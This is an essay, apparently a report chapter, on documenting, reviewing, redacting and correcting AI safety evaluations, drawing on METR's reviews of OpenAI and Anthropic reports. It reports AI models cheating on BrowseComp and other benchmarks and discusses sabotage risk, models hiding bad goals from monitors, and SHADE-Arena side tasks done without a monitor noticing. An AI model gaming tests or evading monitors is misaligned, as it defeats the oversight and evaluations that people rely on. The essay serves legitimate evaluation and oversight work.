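- They expected every pair of model judges to agree on at least 85% of answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77%.

Seven of 14 models did better on HoliSafe without the image, which is a serious problem for a benchmark that is supposed to need images. Without the list, readers could take this as strong evidence that the benchmark doesn't test vision, and they wouldn't know that the researchers had expected a clearer result. With the list included, the researchers can't present the result as exactly what they predicted.

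To know how often predictions came true, readers need the total number of predictions as well as a list of failures. Barrios and Barrios list every prediction with its outcome in their released files. An analysis can still be unsound even if its prediction was written down. One of their predictions failed because, as they admit, the check was badly designed.

Advance specification helps only with the choices that evaluators specify. CAISI committed to its benchmarks, but it doesn't state whether it also fixed the weights, the form of the statistical model or the method for calculating the lag. It chose the formula partly for its "strong predictive performance", so it must have tested the formula or compared it with others on some data. To get the full benefit, evaluators should specify every step from the scores to the headline claim. They can prove the date by publishing a hash of the specification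 in a public archive, as they would for a private set of test items.

### Are the most important claims the hardest to check?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that reproducibility falls as the consequences of a claim rise, which they call an "evidential inversion". They say researchers usually release code, weights and a fixed test set for standard machine-learning results, such as scores on the image benchmark ImageNet. But a model card's conclusion that a model poses little risk to society, which may influence governments, often comes with no traceable method. They also cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100 and found that no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

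The pattern is plausible, but Vishwarupe and colleagues rated the claims by their own judgment and didn't measure a correlation. Their examples also differ in type, since an ImageNet score is a measured result, while "low risk to society" is an interpretation that nobody can reproduce by running code. It would be fairer to compare the scores behind each claim. CAISI's evaluation fits the pattern even on that comparison. Anyone can download V4 and repeat the GPQA-Diamond test, on which it almost matched Opus 4.6, but not the PortBench test, which influenced the headline more.

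Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require an inventory of the safety claims in each paper about highly capable models. Authors would state what they tested, what evidence a reviewer would need and how much of it they can share. The strength of the claim would then depend on access:

| Access to the evidence | What the authors could claim |
|---|---|
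| Public | An ordinary research finding |
| Confidential, for an expert panel | A strong finding with stated limits |
| None, even in confidence | Background information only, not that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release |

Someone should check the entries in an inventory, because they can be wrong. In an example inventory that Vishwarupe and colleagues invented, one entry reads that training "reduces refusal-rate" from 71% to 94%, which is an increase.

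Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. In most cases, authors can submit it for confidential review instead, much as STREAM lets developers give sensitive details to an independent body. Some evidence can't be shared even in confidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues would not allow such evidence to support a claim that a model is safe to release, which seems right for a scientific paper. But a government may still have to act on a credible secret warning about a model, and a rule for scientific papers shouldn't prevent it from doing so.

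The time and resources required are a weaker objection to the inventory than to the panel. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that an inventory would take authors several hours. They propose trialling the panel on at most five papers a year and estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours, shared between five to seven reviewers, or roughly six to 12 hours per reviewer. In their invented example, the evidence includes 2,400 prompts, so even 60 hours would allow only 90 seconds per prompt. The reviewers could read the method and a sample of the records, but they couldn't rerun a large evaluation. The estimate also leaves out secure computing facilities, which partner organisations would have to provide.

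Expert judgment is harder to fit into the scheme. Whether a set of laboratory instructions would really help an attacker may depend on experience that no scoring rule captures, and two groups of experts could disagree without either being mistaken. Reproducing a judgment therefore means giving the same evidence and question to other qualified people and reporting how far they agree. Even simple judgments can vary. When Barrios and Barrios asked three models whether the same answers contained any warning of danger, one found a warning in 48.8%, another in 36.8% and the third in 26.2%. Two human readers, working separately on 100 of the answers, agreed on 98.9% of those they both labelled, so the models' disagreement was not a sign that the question had no answer.

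A panel can also approve a claim that rests on a weak inference. In the invented example, the panel finds enough support for a claim that a model is below a danger threshold. It notes that the model grader disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample, and that the comparison with the threshold didn't account for this error. If the score was close to the threshold, the correction could reverse the conclusion. The panel should have asked for the corrected figure before it endorsed the claim.

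The proposal would cover only some of the claims that matter for open-weight models, because developers usually publish their safety conclusions in model cards, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. But a company could avoid the inventory by leaving its safety claims out of the paper and putting them on its website. A developer could still voluntarily add an inventory to a model card, and a buyer or regulator could refuse to rely on a safety claim that lacks one.

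## How outsiders review a developer's own assessment

Even a complete list of safety claims is the developer's own work, so buyers and regulators may want to know whether anyone outside the company has examined those claims. "Externally reviewed" is a vague label, because the outsider may have read a test plan, read a finished report or run new tests.

### Three types of review

In a review of methods, outsiders judge whether a test could detect the danger it is meant to detect. Suppose the developer of helper-9B, the invented model from the fraud example, shows an outsider a plan for a cybersecurity test that includes two days of work on reducing refusals. The outsider might object that two days is too little. This could improve the test, but even a favourable review wouldn't show that the developer followed the plan or reported the right score.

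Outsiders who review a finished risk argument check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, a reviewer could object that the fraud benchmark is poor evidence that helper-9B is safe enough for a bank's helpline. Reviewers need no computing power to find a bad inference like this, but they have to take much of the evidence on trust.

In an independent evaluation, outsiders gather their own evidence, for example by sending 200 new requests about fraud to helper-9B. But if they haven't seen the developer's reasoning, they may not know which results its conclusion depends on.

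OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent evaluations, methodology reviews, and surveys of experts who have tried a model on tasks from their own field. For GPT-5, biology experts used a version that never refuses and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI's definition of a methodology review includes how the company interprets risk, but the best-known example, the review of its gpt-oss study, was narrower.

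### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible and concluded that it still fell short of the company's High danger level. OpenAI asked outsiders to review this study rather than repeat it because few organisations other than major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do so. This reason is plausible, since Wallace and colleagues assumed in the study that an attacker could spend at least a million dollars on computing.

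The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and a researcher, Daniel Kang. METR (2025) published its own account in October. OpenAI required recommendations to improve elicitation or add evaluations, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and take no more than 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. The time limit alone would probably have ruled out a study of whether novices do better laboratory work with the model's help. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights.

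OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and evaluation transcripts. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had put through similar training. The reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the researchers, according to OpenAI's model card. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss, and METR read the published paper to see what had changed. Even that paper used a near-final checkpoint instead of the released model. Wallace and colleagues describe the two as similar in capability but warn that their figures aren't exactly comparable with the model card's. It would therefore be misleading to say that METR reviewed gpt-oss.

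METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional evaluations, three requests for other information and one on safeguards. It classed six as highly urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Run more checks on ProtocolQA | Corrected the test and reran all models | Implemented |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors | Implemented |
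| Plot how biology and cyber scores change with more computing power during the test | Published plots for one evaluation | Implemented |
| Clarify the computing power, expertise and data available to low-resource attackers | Defined the assumed attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing | Implemented |
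| Give clear criteria for High capability and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA adds, but not the criteria | Partially addressed |

The added training data shows how a review of methods can strengthen a conclusion. The data gave gpt-oss a better chance of reaching expert level at finding faults in laboratory procedures, but Wallace and colleagues report that the model still fell short. If OpenAI had left the data out, a critic could have blamed the low score on inadequate training.

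SecureBio also tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained for biological misuse. Access to this model let outsiders gather useful evidence of their own without OpenAI's training system. Wallace and colleagues report that it averaged about the same as o3 across four automated SecureBio tests, and about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI's model card, which also draws on hands-on testing by SecureBio, ranks the trained version below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Both summaries come from OpenAI, so readers would need SecureBio's own results to see which tests account for the difference.

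Two stronger open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished its evaluation. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself, so its conclusion that gpt-oss would not substantially advance the open-weight frontier rests partly on internal tests.

### Nine recommendations or eight?

METR writes that OpenAI's model card indicates that the company incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's own table shows eight: five on elicitation, two on evaluations, none on safeguards and one request for information. The difference could suggest that OpenAI overcounted by one.

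But the model card gives no separate count for METR. OpenAI reports there that the three reviewers together submitted 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled highly urgent. METR's figure of eight covers only its own recommendations, at any level of urgency. METR may have misread the card's figure, or it may have counted its own proposals in the appendix, which lists what OpenAI did but not who suggested it.

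If METR did count its own proposals, a single disagreement could explain the gap. OpenAI lists the request for clear danger criteria as implemented, whereas METR calls it partially addressed and leaves it out of the eight. Including it would make nine, but neither organisation confirms this explanation.

The larger totals also conflict. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. Even if all five were urgent, adding METR's six would give 11 urgent recommendations, not 12. The two organisations must have counted differently, perhaps because OpenAI merged similar proposals from different reviewers.

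METR and OpenAI had no shared definition of an "implemented" recommendation. METR had asked for plots for both biology and cybersecurity, but accepted plots for one evaluation. OpenAI rejected a proposal to use the best of several attempts in every evaluation, but counted a trial of a similar technique in its cyber tests as an adopted recommendation. Reviewers can prevent this confusion by numbering their recommendations and printing the developer's verdict on each beside their own.

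### The undisclosed danger threshold

METR considered only one of its urgent recommendations unfinished, and it concerned the most important conclusion. METR had asked for clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

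For example, OpenAI's model card reports results on a test of practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. Every model beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. gpt-oss therefore crossed the threshold for this test if it is 63%, but not if it is 80%. OpenAI does give 36.4% as an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, but readers also need to know how OpenAI combines the results of different tests.

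OpenAI has a reasonable case for using judgment, because one faulty benchmark shouldn't decide whether a model is dangerous. But it could publish its thresholds and explain any decision to depart from them. METR would prefer published thresholds that stay the same from one release to the next. As a compromise, it suggests that OpenAI update the thresholds regularly and share each update with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses it.

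OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided whether the model had High capability. Wallace and colleagues state that their paper doesn't make a final determination of the model's risk. METR therefore reviewed the methods behind the evidence, not the group's decision.

### What METR gave up for access

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It reports that this changed none of its conclusions but led to one material edit. In discussing the danger criteria, METR had referred to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers pre-release drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove the reference.

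Companies may share drafts more freely if reviewers can't discuss them in public. But the removed passage concerned the main unresolved disagreement, and without it readers can't tell whether OpenAI dropped clearer criteria from the draft or made only trivial changes.

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research from the work. OpenAI says it checks such publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit approval to those grounds. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. An assessor who hopes for more work may still be reluctant to criticise a client, so a review should state whether the developer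 paid for it. METR's note on independence covers the nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's approval, but not payment.

In exchange, METR saw the methods while OpenAI could still change them. Without an agreement, METR would have had to wait for the published paper, by which time nobody could have recalled the weights. For gpt-oss, the agreement was probably worthwhile, because the review led to a more demanding test. METR's criticism of the thresholds is credible, especially since OpenAI could have blocked it, but for the same reason the absence of other criticisms is only weak evidence that there was nothing else to criticise.

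### Anthropic's pilot report and its two reviews

Five days after METR's account of the gpt-oss review, Anthropic published a finished risk argument together with two reviews of it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assess the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's wishes, will contribute to a later catastrophe. They mainly discuss Claude Opus 4, a closed model, and judge the risk very low but not completely negligible. The exercise was practice for reports that Anthropic's safety policy will require for more capable models.

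Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the internal review, and METR wrote the external one. An internal team knows the company better but is checking its own employer's claims. METR saw a draft of the internal review, so it could follow up on the internal team's doubts. Bowman and colleagues report that both reviewers agreed with the overall assessment of the risk level but questioned some of the evidence and arguments.

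METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much a reviewer can find out by asking questions. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing about deception or other bad behaviour in its reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning, making that reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

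METR also wanted to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR graded each objection by whether it would change the report's main conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. None was critical. The most important objection was that Opus 4 might pursue simple bad goals without writing about them, so monitors could miss the signs. METR considered this unlikely. Readers can see from the grades that METR agreed with the conclusion about risk but had reservations about the argument for it.

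Bowman and colleagues don't accept every criticism in the two reviews. They published without waiting for consensus, which was the better choice because readers can now judge the disagreements for themselves. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

### How to judge redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment on the passages it planned to remove from the public version of the pilot report. METR had both versions and judged the redactions by four criteria. It used the same criteria again in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which is about Claude Opus 4.6.

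Scope means how much the company removed and what kind of information it was. In the pilot report, METR found that the redactions were relatively small and covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters training data. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which assured readers that nothing was missing from other passages.

A redaction counts as justified if the reviewer agrees with the company's stated reason for it. Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report to intellectual property. METR found that one of those four passages contained no intellectual property, but accepted that it was commercially sensitive.

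Reviewers of redactions must weigh the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency. METR thought that all five redactions protected Anthropic with little loss to public understanding, but that Anthropic could safely have published some of the information in one passage. A harder case arose in August 2026, when Anthropic redacted an entire incident from another risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos 5, which had reviewed the draft using internal documents, rated the incident among the most informative about the model's alignment and suggested publishing a less specific version. That review was internal, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, had not used its power to demand an outside audit.

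Materiality is probably the most useful criterion for readers, because it concerns whether the missing text matters to the reviewer's disagreements with the report. In the pilot report, METR identified only two kinds of redaction that mattered to its assessment: estimates of the increase in computing and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information about how its models differed, and the final report described what Anthropic had shared.

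The criteria apply only to text that the developer wrote and then removed. METR notes that Anthropic also privately gave it information that never appeared in the Opus 4.6 report, and that METR did not judge whether the omission was appropriate. A company could therefore get a good verdict on its redactions by leaving unfavorable facts out of the report from the start. Reviewers should also state whether they know of important evidence that the report omits.

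### What a review should contain

These cases suggest eight things that readers need from a review. The table shows how METR's two reviews from October 2025 dealt with them.

| Part | METR on gpt-oss (open weights) | METR on the pilot report (closed models) |
|---|---|---|
| Version examined | A draft with results for o4-mini, then the published paper | The draft of 26 October 2025 |
| Scope | Methods for worst-case biology and cyber tests | The whole argument about sabotage, and the redactions |
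| Access | Documents and a meeting with researchers | A shared chat channel, written answers, calls and one employee interview |
| Evidence seen | Description of training data, test transcripts | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data |
| Findings | 17 recommendations, six urgent | Agreement on the risk, with nine minor and three significant issues |
| Disagreements | Undisclosed criteria for High capability | Whether the model could hide simple bad goals |
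| Developer's response | Lists of adopted and rejected recommendations in the model card | A revised report, with possible improvements in an appendix |
| Conflicts of interest | Nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI's approval, one removed passage | Nondisclosure agreement, review by Anthropic, no changes |

The access a reviewer was given and the evidence they gathered need separate entries, because a reviewer may be allowed to interview anyone in the company but have time to interview only one person. The developer's response should explain why it rejected any recommendations. OpenAI did this for the three urgent recommendations it rejected. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed.

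### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose more demanding reviews, in which independent auditors use confidential information to check a company's safety claims and practices. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Typical length | What it can detect | What it can miss |
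|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
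| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Even relatively small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the pilot report among the first AAL-1 audits. The review matches that level in its length, about ten weeks, and in its reliance on the company's statements. However, AAL-1 normally includes running private tests, and METR used only measurements it had made earlier for other purposes. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so this classification isn't fully independent. The paper also mentions the gpt-oss review as an early example of outside scrutiny but doesn't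 assign it a level. That review would be hard to count as AAL-1 because it covered only the methods of one study.

The proposal supports most of the eight parts. It calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a standard structure for audit reports that includes scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Auditors should be able to set their own criteria, which METR could not fully do when OpenAI defined the scope. Companies should be able to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. METR discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's 2026 review, which goes well beyond correcting errors, and says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

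Brundage and colleagues would also add two entries to the eight in the table. One is the level of assurance, which shows how much the reviewer took on trust. The other states the conditions under which the findings hold, so that readers know when a review no longer applies.

### What carries over to open weights

Only the gpt-oss review concerns an open-weight model. Brundage and colleagues focus on closed models and note that only a subset of their proposal is relevant to open ones. One reason is that much of it deals with getting access to models, and anyone can download open weights. For a closed model, AAL-2 auditors need special access to repeat a sample of the developer's tests and confirm that they have the model the company deploys. Outsiders with open weights need no permission to make these checks and can publish whatever they find. They can repeat the tests if they have the benchmark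 and settings, and confirm that they have the right model by comparing hashes.

This doesn't raise the review to a higher level of assurance, because outsiders still depend on the developer to learn about secret training runs, internal disagreements and undisclosed danger thresholds. The four criteria for redactions and the disclosure of contract terms therefore matter as much as they do for closed models.

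Anthropic's risk argument may not apply to open-weight models because it relied partly on monitoring how people and programs use its models, which a developer can't do for copies on other people's computers. An argument for releasing weights would have to show that the model is safe enough without monitoring, and after hostile training. A review of a closed model can expire when the company changes the model. Better training techniques can make a review of open weights outdated, so a review that finds an open-weight model safe even after hostile training should set a date for repeating the test.

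Timing matters most when outsiders review an open-weight model, because the developer cannot restrict access to weights that people have already downloaded. The reviewers' own account should therefore be public before the weights are available. OpenAI summarised the reviewers' recommendations in the model card when it released gpt-oss, but METR's own account, including its unresolved objection about thresholds, came out more than two months later.

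## Correcting and versioning reports and reviews

Someone may find an error in a published safety report, or the report may go out of date because the model, the test or the outside evidence has changed. Readers then need to know which findings they can still use, and a single label such as "version 2" doesn't give them that information.

### Four version numbers

The model, the benchmark, the analysis and the conclusion can each change independently, so each needs its own version number. For example, when DeepSeek released a different V4 Pro in August 2026, the April preview's scores were still correct for the preview but no longer described the model people got under that name.

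A benchmark can also change while keeping the same name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test of how often Claude models respond harmlessly to clearly harmful requests. Anthropic had recently added prompts in Hindi and requests about high-yield explosives, so the card's scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards, even though those models had not changed. A statement such as "Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.69% of requests" is therefore complete only if it also gives the version of the test. Anthropic also corrected a benchmark's name in the card from "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified". The correction changed no scores, but without it readers might have compared the card's scores on that benchmark with scores from a different version.

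The analysis is everything between the model's answers and the published scores, including the grading, the rules for excluding runs and the statistics. Changing the analysis can change every score, even if the model's answers stay the same.

Evidence from elsewhere can change a conclusion even when the original measurements stay the same. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its developer's work, with catastrophic results, was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

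A report on a hypothetical model, helper-9B, could begin with a line such as "model 4f2c91e, benchmark 1.0, analysis 1.1, conclusions 2.0". Readers would then know that the evaluators had corrected their analysis and revised a conclusion without changing the model weights or test items.

### Three questions out of 1,266

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find hard-to-find information on the web. It measures a capability, not safety, but Anthropic's correction of Opus 4.6's score is a good example because readers can check it. Anthropic first reported a best single-agent score of 83.97%. On 6 March 2026 it lowered the score to 83.73%, because improved software for detecting cheating had flagged three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked them as wrong and did not rerun the questions.

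The benchmark has 1,266 questions. A score of 83.97% means 1,063 correct answers, and 83.73% means 1,060, so the change matches the explanation exactly.

Anthropic also corrected the score for a setup in which one agent delegates research to others. The software flagged 11 answers. This time Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran those questions, and the model got eight right.

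| Setup | Correct before | Newly flagged | What Anthropic did | Correct after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1,063 | 3 | Marked them wrong | 1,060 | 83.97% → 83.73% |
| Several agents | 1,099 | 11 | Reran them; 8 were right | 1,096 | 86.81% → 86.57% |

Both setups lost three correct answers, so the gap between them stayed at 2.8 points. But Anthropic treated the two setups differently. If it had marked all 11 answers wrong, the multi-agent score would have been 85.94% and the gap 2.2 points. A rerun is fairer to a model that could have found the answer legitimately, while marking answers wrong takes fewer resources. Evaluators should treat any scores they compare the same way.

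Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration. The card's graph of scores at different computing budgets now combines one corrected score with others that nobody has rechecked. Anthropic discloses this in the changelog, the dated list of changes at the front of the card, so careful readers can allow for it.

The BrowseComp correction was the second of its kind. On 17 February, Anthropic had lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% because improved detection software had found three missed cases of cheating. When evaluators find a gap in a cheating detector, they should list every benchmark that relied on it and state which they have rechecked.

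Whether a correction is material depends on the claim someone wants to support. The BrowseComp correction lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.24 points, which is trivial for a reader interested in web research because the margin of error for 1,266 questions is about two points either way. The 14 newly flagged answers may matter much more than the score to a reader who wants to know whether the model cheats.

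### What changelogs leave out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May with wrong numbers for Claude Code Impossible Tasks, a test of whether a model cheats on coding tasks that it can't complete honestly. Anthropic published the right numbers on 5 August, in an addendum about the next model, but did not correct the original card until 2 September. For four weeks, the two documents contained different results for the same test. The changelog entry gives neither the old numbers nor the new ones and refers readers to a footnote, so unlike with BrowseComp, they can't judge the size of the error from the changelog alone.

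Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 contains a more serious correction. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, but the training data also drew on the public test questions. The card's original figure showed scores on that public test set, so the model had probably seen some of the questions. Anthropic replaced the figure with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training. The changelog explains both changes clearly.

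The same changelog lists a new paragraph stating that Anthropic had continued to refrain from training on the model's written reasoning. This important safety claim appears alongside the removal of a duplicate "of" and a corrected figure number. A changelog would be easier to use if it put changes to results and safety claims first and typo fixes last.

Corrections to commitments need as much care as corrections to scores. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic committed to writing sabotage risk reports for future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. The Opus 4.6 card first said this commitment covered all future models exceeding Opus 4.5. Anthropic then added "frontier" to make the description accurate, but the corrected sentence still lacks "clearly". The omission made no difference for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic wrote the report anyway, but it could matter for a model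 only slightly better than Opus 4.5.

Changelogs can omit known problems. Opus 4.6's card includes results on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic privately told METR that these experiments had methodological issues and that the model probably performs worse than reported. The card's changelog up to 6 March doesn't correct the SHADE-Arena results. The error is on the cautious side, since it overstates the model's ability to sabotage, but METR writes that learning of it made them expect slightly more undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

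CAISI's evaluation of the April release of DeepSeek V4 Pro has even less detail about its revision. The bottom of the page lists a release date of 1 May 2026 and an update date of 2 May, with no explanation of the change. The page contains a widely quoted estimate that the model was eight months behind the frontier, and someone who quoted it on 1 May can't tell from the page whether the estimate or the scores behind it have changed. The update may have only corrected a spelling mistake, or the website's software may record a new date after any edit. A sentence such as "Corrected a label in Figure 3; no results changed" would have been enough.

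Readers who have the earlier version can find unexplained changes themselves. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card (2026) has a changelog between its cover and abstract, and a copy without the changelog is available at a separate web address. A link from the changelog would make that copy easier to find. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for AI developers, opens with the date of its last update and a link to an older version.

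### How one error can change a whole series

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. An error in the fitting can therefore affect the estimates for many models at once, even if every run record is correct.

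METR corrected its analysis in March 2026, lowering its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* describes the correction. METR's uncorrected January table listed a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A 20% cut would reduce that to 256 minutes.

Such a fix can also change the trend. The time that horizons take to double is:

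doubling time = time between two models / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months before Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 60 minutes in the January table. From these two models alone, the doubling time is 9 / log₂(320/60), or 3.7 months. If the fix cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left the older model's unchanged, the doubling time would be 9 / log₂(256/60), or 4.3 months. If it cut both by 20%, their ratio would stay the same, and so would the doubling time.

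Evaluators therefore need to recalculate the whole series, the trend line and any forecasts that depend on it, not just one entry in the table, and then publish the old and new values side by side. For example, METR's January estimate that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 depends on the series. Someone who compares a model's corrected horizon with an older model's uncorrected one will underestimate progress.

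Reviews can also depend on such numbers. METR cited its time-horizon measurements as one reason to think Opus 4.6 was too different from Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be very reassuring. If the fix reduced both models' horizons by the same proportion, this comparison would still hold, but a claim about the longest task Opus 4.6 can complete would need a new number.

### METR's paired reviews

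On two occasions in 2026, METR published two reviews of the same Anthropic document, one covering the text as METR first received it and the other taking account of Anthropic's revisions.

The first pair is about the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. METR received one version on 11 February, sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and received a revised report on 3 March. The next day, it submitted both its reviews to Anthropic for approval to publish.

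METR's February review contains eight significant issues and 15 minor ones, and its March review contains six significant issues and nine minor ones. METR dropped two of the significant issues. The first was an objection that Anthropic, in its argument, treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the main source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training might also produce them. The second was a request for a clearer account of the capabilities a model would need for sabotage.

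| METR's view of Anthropic's claims | February review | March review |
|---|---|---|
| Overall sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |
| Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Anthropic's revisions therefore improved the argument without changing METR's main conclusion or resolving its doubts about hidden goals.

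Both reviews reproduce every removed objection in an appendix, so readers can see what changed without comparing the documents. METR also says there that it updated the text of a small number of other issues, but it doesn't list those edits. For instance, it wrote in February that the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 "are significant enough" to prevent strong reassurance from the older model, and in March it changed this to "plausibly significant enough". Readers can't tell whether Anthropic supplied new evidence or METR decided to be more cautious. A changelog should include changes in the strength of a claim as well as additions and deletions.

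The second pair covers the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argues that there is very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In its original review, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but it was persuaded by what had emerged since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

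METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In a survey of 16 people, an error like this would turn "none of 15, with one missing" into "none of 16". The difference is small, but METR classed the error as a significant issue in how Anthropic presented its evidence.

METR recommends the original review of this section because it represents METR's judgment of the report "as originally received". METR (2026) recommends the February review of the sabotage report for the same reason. In both cases, METR expected Anthropic to update the public report later, possibly in wording METR had not anticipated. The original reviews also show how well Anthropic had supported its claims before it responded to METR's criticism. If METR had published only the updated reviews, readers might have thought the first versions of the reports were stronger than they were.

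METR sensibly promises another review if the public updates contain changes that materially affect its opinions. But its web page on the second pair summarises only the original review, so readers have to open the updated one to find out whether METR's verdict changed.

Dates can be ambiguous as version labels. Anthropic says it published its sabotage report on 10 February, while METR says it reviewed the 11 February version. The two texts may be identical apart from redactions. A version number and a hash of each file would make this clear without revealing the redacted passages.

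### A correction from start to finish

Suppose the developer of helper-9B releases its weights and safety report on 1 July. Version 1.0 of the report states that the model gave unsafe answers to 36 of 200 fraud requests, or 18%. Two weeks later, an outside researcher reads the published answers and notices that the model grader was given only the first 1,000 characters of each answer. The grader had marked 14 answers as safe that began with a warning about fraud but ended with a usable scam message.

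The developer should keep version 1.0 online at its original address, with a notice at the top that links to the new version. Other people may have quoted the old numbers, and their readers need to be able to find the source. If the old version contains dangerous details, the developer can redact them and say so.

A correction notice should describe the error, when it began, who found it and how. Writing only "We improved our grading" would hide that the old scores were wrong. Crediting the researcher who found the error also encourages other people to report errors.

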